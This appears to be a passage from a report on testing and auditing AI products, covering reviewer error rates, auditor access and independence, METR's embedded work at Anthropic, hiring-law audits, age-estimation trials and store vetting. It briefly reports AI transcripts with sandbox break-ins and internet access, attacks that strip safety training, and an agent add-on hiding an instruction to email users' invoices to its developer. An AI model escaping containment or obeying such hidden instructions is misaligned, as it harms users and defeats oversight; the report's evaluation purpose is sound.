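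Incident reports can't show how often a failure happens, and they depend on someone looking for failures. A vendor that has published no incident reports may have had no incidents, or it may not have looked for them.

### Test the people who use it

Errors do less harm if someone catches them. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant, where a person reviews its output before it takes effect, but unacceptable if it works alone. This argument depends on how reliably the reviewer catches errors.

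Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when one should have questioned it. In the Los Angeles experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, wrong suggestions cut caseworkers' accuracy on easy questions from 75% to about 30%. The suggestions therefore misled at least three in five of the caseworkers who would otherwise have been right. Caseworkers at their own desks might check more carefully than in the experiment, or less carefully if they had a long queue.

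Reviewers also reject correct answers, as caseworkers in the same experiment did. The error rate after review therefore depends on how often the system is wrong (*w*), the share of its errors that reviewers correct (*c*), and the share of its correct answers that they make wrong (*s*).

errors after review = *w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)*s*

Suppose the city's chatbot is wrong 7% of the time, and caseworkers correct 30% of its errors but introduce errors into 2% of its correct replies. The final error rate is 0.07 × 0.7 + 0.93 × 0.02, or 6.8%. Paying caseworkers to read 40,000 replies a year would reduce the number of wrong replies by only about 100.

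The city can estimate *c* and *s* from its practice session with deliberately wrong replies. Some of the errors should be subtle, such as an outdated income limit in an otherwise correct reply, because people may catch only the obvious ones. A second group of caseworkers should answer the same questions without the chatbot, to show what the first group would have got right anyway.

### Record what triggers each failure and who would notice

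For each failure mode, the tester should record what triggers it, how often it happens, how much harm it does and whether anyone would notice, because a list of wrong answers is hard to act on. An entry for the city's chatbot might look like this.

| | |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A resident asks about two programmes in one message |
| Failure | The reply covers only the first programme |
| Frequency | 18 of 60 test messages; about 4% of real messages are of this kind |
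| Severity | Usually a second inquiry, but a missed deadline in 3 of the 60 tests |
| Would anyone notice? | Probably not, because what the reply does cover is correct |

The trigger should be specific enough for someone else to reproduce the failure, and the record should include the product's version and settings. Because the tester chose the 60 messages deliberately, estimating the failure's frequency requires both how often the trigger occurs in real use and how often the chatbot fails when it does. Four percent of the city's 40,000 messages a year is 1,600, and if the chatbot fails on 30% of those, about 480 residents get an incomplete reply. With only 60 tests, the true number could be from about 300 to 670.

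Assessors should keep the severity of failures separate from their frequency. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying how often an agent breaks a rule by the average severity, counting a minor violation as 0.25, a moderate one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of tasks gets the same score as one that commits a serious violation in 2.5%, but few companies would think them equally safe. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters.

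Whether anyone notices a failure depends on what records exist and who reads them. In the airline tests, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. According to Princeton University's comment to NIST, the researchers found this by analysing full transcripts, and the final accuracy scores would not have revealed it.

Having full transcripts does not guarantee finding every failure. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and found three. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January 2026, and found that set only in August, while preparing files for the evaluation organisation METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

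A buyer usually has fewer records and less computing power, but it can look for one known failure at a time. The city could search for incoming messages that name two programmes and check whether the replies mention both. Some failures will appear only after deployment, and the city can add them to the list as it finds them.

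## What can outside auditors see, and how independent are they?

Testing a system from the outside cannot settle some questions, such as whether the vendor ran a test and withheld the result. Answering that takes access that usually only the vendor can grant. The vendor also often chooses and pays the auditor. The value of an audit therefore depends on what the auditor could see and what the auditor stood to lose by criticising the product.

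### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes auditors' access using terms from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor train the model further and inspect its internal workings, including its parameters and the intermediate numbers it calculates for each input. Grey-box access falls between the two; the auditor might, for example, see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. The paper adds its own term, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how the company built and uses the system.

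| Access | What the auditor gets | Questions it helps to settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | Replies to the auditor's inputs | How often is the system wrong on these cases? Is a particular failure possible? | Why it fails, and whether rarer failures exist |
| Internal workings (white-box) | Parameters, intermediate calculations, further training | Did safety training remove a harmful ability or only hide it? | What the company knew and decided |
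| Training data and company records (outside-the-box) | Data, code, internal test results, documents | Were the test questions in the training data? Did the company leave out bad results? | How the system behaves on a buyer's own cases |

More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. The Michigan researchers needed only the scores from Epic's first sepsis model and their own hospital's records to find out how well the model worked before doctors began to act. They could not have learned from the model's parameters when the doctors acted. Anyone could have found the errors in Workado's detector by running it, but establishing that Workado had never checked for them required information from inside the company.

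### Why outputs may not be enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits miss too much, mainly because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a message contains an odd phrase found in one in a million messages. An auditor who sends 10,000 ordinary messages has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which small changes to an input make bad behaviour more likely, and use them to search for failures. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using open models whose parameters they had, and then found that the attacks also worked on the closed models.

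Black-box auditors also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked the model's answer. If it was the filter, the chatbot might start answering such requests when the vendor changes it. Further training can reveal similar problems. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of some models by training them on a small number of harmful examples, which suggests that the safety training had hidden the dangerous abilities without removing them.

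A developer that knows the test can also correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers helps little, because language models' explanations often do not match how they reached an answer.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* argues that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the least an auditor needs. Testing outputs gives concrete evidence about the system under audit, works on any kind of model, and is easy to repeat. These positions are compatible. A city can find out how often a chatbot misstates the rules on food assistance by checking the chatbot's replies. A claim that a model *cannot* help someone write malicious software is much harder to support by testing outputs, because it covers inputs that nobody has tried.

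Casper and colleagues acknowledge that white-box tools for interpreting a model's internal workings are imperfect, and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis up to large models. Many vendors also cannot grant white-box access because they rent the model from another company.

### Security and secrecy

Companies object that deeper access could leak their models or trade secrets. A rival could copy a leaked model, and a criminal could remove its safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company does not publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Google went further when lobbying the European Union over the AI Act in 2021. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to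 source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

A company can limit the risk of leaks during an outside audit in three ways. It can keep the model on its own servers and let auditors run white-box tests through a restricted connection. It can bring auditors to its offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Or it can rely on confidentiality agreements and professional penalties, as financial auditing does. Employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

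These measures do not remove the risk. A restricted connection can still reveal enough information to reconstruct parts of a model, and designing one that is both safe and flexible is still an open research problem. Casper and colleagues also concede that, without legal backing, a company may have less control over visiting auditors than over its own staff.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can prepare for them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting both sides' secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that does this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

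### A college that can adjust only the outputs

Buyers often have even less access than auditors, although they are responsible for the consequences. A September 2026 study examined one such buyer, a public college in Ontario that uses purchased software to predict which new students will not complete their programmes. Advisers use the predictions to decide whom to help. The college cannot change the model, so if the predictions treat groups of students unequally, it can do little except adjust the scores afterwards.

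In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six published methods for making such adjustments. They could not experiment on the vendor's model either, so they built a replica of the same general type from the college's records of 168,550 students. They then treated the replica as sealed and measured the results on 42,138 students kept out of training. The table shows the results for women and men under one method, which reverses selected predictions.

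| | Women, before | Men, before | Gap | Women, after | Men, after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students flagged as at risk | 12.2% | 23.0% | 10.8 | 3.7% | 8.6% | 4.9 |
| Successful students flagged by mistake | 3.4% | 6.9% | 3.5 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3 |
| Unsuccessful students missed | 56.1% | 40.6% | 15.5 | 83.7% | 73.4% | 10.3 |

All three fairness gaps shrank because the system flagged far fewer people, and it now missed most of the students who needed help. A dashboard that tracked the gaps would still show progress. The researchers call this "fairness theatre", where the fairness measures converge while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

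Two other methods helped the wrong group when applied to domestic and international students. The researchers had set up both methods to assume that the smaller group was disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. With one of these methods, the system wrongly predicted success for 77% of the international students who were unsuccessful, up from 56%.

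Lack of access explains only part of what went wrong. When the researchers chose the disadvantaged group based on the results instead of its size, one of the two methods narrowed the gap. They could also see the harm using only the scores and the students' later outcomes, both of which a real college has. But a college has no way to find out which inputs cause the gap, or to retrain the model without them. The study covers one college and a replica, and McConvey and colleagues do not expect the exact error rates to apply to other systems.

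### New York City's hiring audits

Legislators can make audits mandatory. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

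The auditor needs little access. They calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divide each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 often counts as a warning sign in US discrimination cases. The law does not require the employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio, and the auditor doesn't examine whether the tool picks good workers.

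In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that a manager still made the real decision, which could put their tool outside the law. An outsider cannot tell these cases from a violation, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

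Nearly all of the 18 published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them. The audits are therefore weak evidence about bias in hiring software generally.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Staff at the city's 311 helpline misdirected three-quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's auditors made about these tools. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. More access to the software would not have solved this problem, because many employers could avoid an audit and few people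 were checking.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The developers of the most advanced models have begun to let some outsiders see much more. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given a team from the nonprofit METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work with company equipment in the company's offices. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, quotes the terms, under which METR has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction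 justified.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay can matter to a buyer as much as a redaction, because a warning may arrive after the buyer has signed a contract.

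METR used its access at Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks from August. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

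Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October terms describe. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Even with access to the redacted evidence, METR could not settle the question of acceleration, because much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

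METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and found a more precise estimate of the speed-up from AI than the public could see. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. The public one described the speed-up as substantial but less than double, while the private one gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above two plausible. One of its indicators implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

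In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Evaluators who depend on interviews also need staff to feel free to talk. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its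 interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not show whose account is right. But whatever the company intended, employees at any AI company who have read about the case might now be more careful with outside assessors. An auditor can reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before the work starts, what staff may share and with whom.

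### Who pays, and who can end the access?

Outside evaluators run a minority of the published safety tests on advanced models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Developers ran 68% of them internally. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received funding from developers they helped to evaluate.

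In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose rules, many of them from financial auditing, for relationships between auditors and the companies they audit. Payment should never depend on the result. An audit firm should not rely heavily on one client, and its staff should wait before moving to or from a company it audits. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can raise concern, but advanced AI has so few developers that auditors might struggle to stay below that level. Even a fixed fee leaves a problem if the company chooses the auditor, because the auditor may want to be hired again. The researchers therefore want payment models that do not depend on the audited company.

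METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, but it received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. An evaluator can also depend on a company in other ways. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

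Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority, because a bank cannot send its regulator away. Still, METR has publicly questioned Anthropic's view of its own warning threshold and reported how much evidence the company withheld. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have done neither. It is unclear what would happen if METR found something much more damaging.

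Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, also reports political attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long promoted work on the risks of advanced AI. An evaluator with those ties might exaggerate dangers, while one that depends on a developer might play them down, so a buyer needs to know about both kinds of connection. The pool of evaluators is also small. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so anything it misses could affect what the public learns about two of the leading developers.

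### What companies do with the findings

An audit protects users only if someone acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers identified 1,120 findings and classed 211 of them as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable company's models. Of those 211, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%).

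The 86% would include warnings that companies acted on quietly, because a response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and the company publicly linked it to the finding. Companies have some reason to stay quiet, because describing a fix can reveal the original weakness. But a buyer who reads about a flaw then has to test for it or ask the vendor to find out whether it still exists.

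The researchers found a documented government policy response to only 40 of the 211 hazard findings, and only one case involved binding action. Most AI evaluators can only publish their findings, whereas food, drug and aviation regulators can demand a response and check that the company has fixed the problem.

### How to read an audit report

"Independently audited" can describe anything from two weeks of questioning a chatbot to several months of work inside a company. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) lists six features that an audit report should describe. It scores 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025, giving each feature 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive.

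| Feature | What the report should state | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | What they tested, for what use, and what would make the result out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure, and why it measures what they wanted to know | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | What they could see, and how much time, money and computing power they had | 0.35 |
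| Integrity | Who chose them and who paid | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how to report errors | 1.10 |

The reports disclosed the least about access and integrity, the two features readers most need to judge an auditor's position. Only three of the 20 gave any information on integrity, all from developers describing their own models. The seven reports from Apollo Research, METR and the UK government's AI institute gave none. The scores measure only what the reports disclosed, so some of those evaluators may have been entirely independent without saying so. METR's 2026 report on Anthropic discloses much more about access and redactions.

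Staufer and colleagues also ask auditors to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The 20 reports were weakest on assumptions, and 8 stated none.

It is normal for a vendor to pay the auditor, and this doesn't make a report worthless, but the reader should know who selected the auditor, whether the auditor does other work for the vendor, and whether the vendor could have stopped publication. If the report doesn't include this information, a buyer can ask for the engagement letter, which sets out these terms.

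An audit finding applies only to what the auditor tested. Suppose the vendor of a city's benefits chatbot supplies an audit that found "no significant issues". The auditor spent two weeks testing last year's version in English, using questions the vendor had suggested. The finding may be accurate, but it doesn't cover Spanish, the current version or the questions residents ask. The city could still use the report to decide where to concentrate its own tests. A careful auditor states the limits of the testing in the finding itself, for example by writing that three weeks of testing through the public interface found no evidence of a particular failure.

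An audit report should state whether the company had a right to redact, whether it used that right, and whether the conclusions depend on the missing material. If they do, the reader has an expert's opinion without the evidence needed to check it. Brundage and colleagues think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can.

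### How much assurance an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an audit could have detected. They designed the levels for companies that build the most advanced models.

| Level | Duration | What auditors see | What they can detect | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions, a few internal documents | Glaring problems | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
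| 2. Moderate | Months | Some internal workings, internal records, interviews with staff | Selective reporting, gaps between policy and practice | Sophisticated fraud, hidden systems | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, records and decisions | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections of facilities | Deliberate deception | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

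The costs are rough estimates. In January 2026, the researchers considered the top two levels not yet feasible. They recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's work at Anthropic resembles the second level in access and length, but it covered a narrow question about the pace of research, so it does not provide second-level assurance about Anthropic's products.

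The people proposing more auditing have a stake in it. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits. Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 paper on access, also co-wrote *Audit Cards*, *Frontier AI Auditing* and the Belfer Center study, so these four works are not independent opinions. Their arguments may still be right, but few have been tested in practice. For instance, nobody has shown that second-level audits catch more problems per dollar than first-level ones.

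A first-level audit would cost more than many organisations pay for the product. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype from Carnegie Mellon University for more ordinary systems. The paper distinguishes an audit, which usually looks for faults in a finished system, from assurance, which also examines how people built and run the system and recommends improvements along the way. The researchers wanted a method that covers process and results, includes everyone involved from managers to the people affected, gives clear instructions, produces concrete recommendations, and has evidence that it works.

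Their prototype has four parts. A chart shows who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life. The assessor uses interview questions to find out whether those people did their jobs, and a scoring guide to compare the system with good practice. A report template, based partly on business accounting, presents the results and recommendations. In the city's case, an assessor might ask the vendor who updates the income limits, ask caseworkers how they report a wrong reply, and look for a record showing that someone corrected one.

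The researchers tried the prototype on a tool that labels business documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed six experts. The method identified problems specific to each system, and the results suggested that it was usable in both organisations, although assessors needed flexibility and careful timing. This is early evidence, because the people who designed the method also carried out both pilots. A useful next test would be for two outside teams to score the same system separately and compare their results. The materials are public, so a city could already ask a vendor the interview questions before signing a contract.

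## How can platform operators check AI products made by others?

A platform operator may buy another company's AI tool to judge its own users, as a social network does when it estimates their ages from selfies. It may also host AI products that other companies offer to its users, as an app store does.

Both cases differ from an ordinary purchase like the invented city's chatbot, which answers 40,000 questions a year from residents who want a correct reply. A large social network may have to check ten million people within weeks, and some of them will try to fool the check. A store has to judge a stream of products from developers it has never met, a few of whom want to get something harmful past it.

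### NIST's tests of age estimation

Age estimation software guesses a person's age, usually from a photo of their face. It needs no identity document, which makes it attractive to platforms with millions of users. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a continuing NIST test of algorithms that developers submit voluntarily. The August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms. The test uses about 11 million photos from visa applications, arrests, immigration interviews and border crossings, all with official records of the person's age.

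For people aged 18 to 24, the average error on the immigration interview photos ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years, depending on the algorithm. Photo quality also mattered. One of Yoti's algorithms had an average error of 2.4 years on police photos and 4.3 years on border photos, which officers take with a webcam.

Because of these errors, a service for over-18s would usually set its pass mark well above 18. Under a "Challenge 25" rule, anyone who looks 25 or older gets in, and everyone else has to prove their age another way. The table shows three of the algorithms at pass marks of 25 and 28. The last row is a calculation for software that never makes a mistake.

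| Algorithm | 17-year-olds let in, pass mark 25 | 17-year-olds let in, pass mark 28 | Adults sent to a second check, pass mark 25 | Adults sent to a second check, pass mark 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 001 | 2.4% | 0.7% | 13.0% | 19.0% |
| Czech Technical University 001 | 14.8% | 4.2% | 11.9% | 18.8% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu 001 | 52.2% | 26.3% | 4.8% | 10.7% |
| Perfect software | 0% | 0% | 13.0% | 18.5% |

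The figures for adults give equal weight to each age from 18 to 71. Seven of those 54 ages are below the pass mark of 25, so even perfect software would send 13% of adults to a second check. To reduce that share, a platform would have to lower the pass mark, which would let in more children.

Averages also hide large differences between groups. With a pass mark of 25, one Innovatrics algorithm let in 4.8% of 17-year-olds overall, but 17% of young women born in East Africa and almost no young men born in Eastern Europe. Newer algorithms have narrowed such gaps, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. By May 2026, the lowest rate of wrongly admitted minors under Challenge 25 was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point.

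These results are useful for choosing between vendors because every algorithm gets the same photos. They are a weaker guide to performance on a platform because the test does not cover live sessions, in which people can try again, or attempts to cheat, such as with make-up or disguises.

### Australia's trial

The Australian government funded a trial to find out whether such tools could support a law that bars under-16s from having social media accounts. A British firm, the Age Check Certification Scheme, ran the trial, which covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors. For age estimation, the testers used school students and "mystery shoppers" whose real ages they knew, and ran more than 27,000 facial image tests.

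The headline findings in Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025) were that age checks can work "privately, efficiently and effectively" and that the trial had independently validated the vendors' claims. The error rates are in a separate volume, Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), and are combined across six vendors' systems that checked whether a person was 16 or over.

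| True age | Wrongly passed as 16 or over | Wrongly blocked as under 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25.2% | |
| 13 | 38.3% | |
| 14 | 59.4% | |
| 15 | 73.3% | |
| 16 | | 13.9% |
| 17 | | 8.7% |
| 18 | | 2.4% |
| 19 | | 6.3% |
| 20 | | 4.0% |
| 21 and over | | 1.4% |

A typical 15-year-old is about six months short of 16. If the systems had guessed too high as often as too low, fewer than half of the 15-year-olds would have passed. Nearly three-quarters did, so the systems must have tended to overestimate their ages.

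The table overstates the technology's performance because it leaves out two vendors with consistently poor results, which the testers thought would skew it unfairly. The volume's text also gives lower rates of wrongful blocking than the table, 8.5% for 16-year-olds and 2.6% for 17-year-olds. A platform relying on the trial would have to ask which figures are right.

The headlines and the error rates can both be accurate. Much of the validation checked whether vendors had described their methods and capabilities honestly, which a vendor can do even if its system cannot tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. The Age Check Certification Scheme considers it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect age estimation to enforce an exact age limit, and recommends a buffer. With a limit of 16, a platform could accept only people who appear to be at least 19 or 20 and send those closer to the limit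 to another check. Few younger children would get through, but most real 16- and 17-year-olds would have to take the second check, and many of them have fewer identity documents than adults do.

John Pane, who chairs the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the advisory board in August 2025 over the trial's preliminary report and press release. The group's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released* mentions its earlier complaint that the evidence contradicted some of the claims.

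NIST has also tested age-estimation algorithms on people aged 13 to 16, the range that matters most here. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* reports a lowest average error of about two years, which is enough for an algorithm to estimate a 14-year-old's age as 16.

### What happened when platforms began checking

The law took effect on 10 December 2025. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, covers ten platforms. They had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 300,000 others by March. One child may have several accounts, so these totals are not counts of children. The regulator also warns against using them to judge whether a platform has complied.

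Surveys give a better idea of the effect. In early 2026 eSafety asked 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 whether their child had an account on any of the platforms. The share with an account fell from 49.7% before the law to 31.3% after it. But about seven in ten children who had an account on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok before the law still had it.

A larger study, which follows more than 4,000 children and families, found a smaller change. eSafety reported in July that the share of under-16s with an account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, had fallen from 85.9% to 81.5%. One possible reason for the difference is that parents do not know about every account. The same study found that parents of girls and of 10- to 12-year-olds had become less aware of what their children were doing on social media.

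Inaccurate face estimates explain only part of this. Of the parents whose child had kept an account, 66.8% put this down at least partly to the platform, which had so far requested no age check. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* that KJR, the Melbourne firm that ran the tests for the government's trial, also opened 50 accounts on nine of the ten platforms. Each account had a stated age of 16, and no platform asked for proof. According to Stanciuc, platforms are supposed to estimate a rough age from each user's general activity and send likely minors to a closer check.

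KJR's test was small, and some platforms might have asked for proof later, once the new accounts had more activity to analyse. But even a face check that made no errors would have made no difference to those 50 accounts. Operators therefore have to test both the tool they bought and the whole process a user goes through, including the rule that decides who gets checked.

Some platforms also used the tool in ways that made its errors worse. eSafety found that some had encouraged children who had already given an age under 16 to take an age check. In remarks quoted in Biometric Update's *Social media giants not properly following Australia age check rules, says eSafety*, the regulator argued that these platforms would have known that many of them would get "a false 16+ outcome". A child's own admission of being under 16 is much stronger evidence than the estimate that replaced it.

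Other platforms let children repeat the same check until they passed. One had allowed an average of 24 face checks a day before it reversed the practice, the regulator told FBC News. If a child had a 10% chance of passing each check and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once in 24 would be 92%. Attempts by the same child are not independent, because the face stays the same, but NIST found that age estimates for one person vary with expression, glasses and the video frame. The failure rate for a single photo can therefore greatly understate how often children get in. An operator should measure how many under-age testers get in when they can try as often as real users can.

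Social media companies have urged caution about the early data, according to iTnews' *Social media firms urge caution on early Australia under-16 ban data* (2026). Three months is a short time, and eSafety describes the results as early and says they do not establish whether any platform broke the law. eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. To win a penalty in court, it would have to show that a platform had failed to take "reasonable steps", which depends on what else the platform could have done and at what cost.

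### Ten million adults and a 1% error rate

If an age-check tool wrongly blocks 1% of adults, its vendor could fairly call it 99% accurate for adults. On a platform that checks ten million adults, it would wrongly block 100,000 of them. Those adults need a way to appeal, and blocked children will use it too.

Suppose a million under-16s also take the check and the tool blocks 90% of them. Half of the blocked adults and 10% of the blocked children appeal. Staff get 5% of each group's appeals wrong.

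| | Adults | Under-16s |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Blocked | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Appeal | 50,000 | 90,000 |
| Get in on appeal | 47,500 | 4,500 |
| Still blocked | 52,500 | 895,500 |

Most of the 140,000 appeals come from children, so staff cannot believe everyone who appeals. At ten minutes each, the appeals would take about 23,000 hours to review. If they all arrived in the first month, the platform would need about 155 full-time reviewers to finish them that month. With only 15 reviewers, some adults would be locked out for most of a year.

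More than half of the wrongly blocked adults never get back in, nearly all because they did not appeal. Some will have given up, and others may have no document to send. If the platform estimated the tool's errors from successful appeals, it would count 52,000, about half the true number of wrongly blocked adults, and 4,500 of those appeals would be from children.

The appeal also has to use different evidence from the original check. With another selfie, a young-looking adult would probably be misjudged again, and a child would get another chance to pass. Someone without a passport or driving licence needs another option, such as a check through a bank or mobile phone company. The platform should keep the person's messages and photos while the appeal is open, because restoring an empty account does not undo the harm.

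A platform can't use appeals to count the 100,000 children the tool wrongly let in, because those children have no reason to complain. Parents and teachers may report them, but eSafety found that reporting options were often hard to find or use. A platform can get a better estimate by randomly sampling users who passed the check and asking them for stronger proof of age. If it samples only accounts that look suspicious, it won't learn how many children it is missing among the rest.

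### What stores check before listing a product

A platform operator might host other companies' chatbots, downloadable models, and add-ons that give an AI agent new instructions or tools, such as access to a calendar. It cannot test each product as thoroughly as a hospital tests a sepsis model, so operators usually combine developers' statements with automated scans and some human review.

Developers' statements are the easiest evidence to collect. A store can ask who made the product, which model it uses, what data it collects and where it sends that data. Honest developers may answer as vaguely as the vendors who filled in the GovAI Coalition's FactSheets, and dishonest ones can lie. The answers are more useful when the store can compare them with what the product does. If a developer states that a note-taking app keeps everything on the user's phone, the store can run the app and see whether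 it contacts an outside server.

Automated scans can check every submission for known malicious code, exposed passwords and requests for more access than the product seems to need. Some types of model file can run code as soon as someone opens them, so a store that hosts models has to scan them like any other program. Agent add-ons are harder to scan because the harmful part may be ordinary English. For example, an add-on for sorting invoices could include an instruction to email a copy of each one to the developer. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss this, and the same instruction might be legitimate in an add-on for an accountancy firm.

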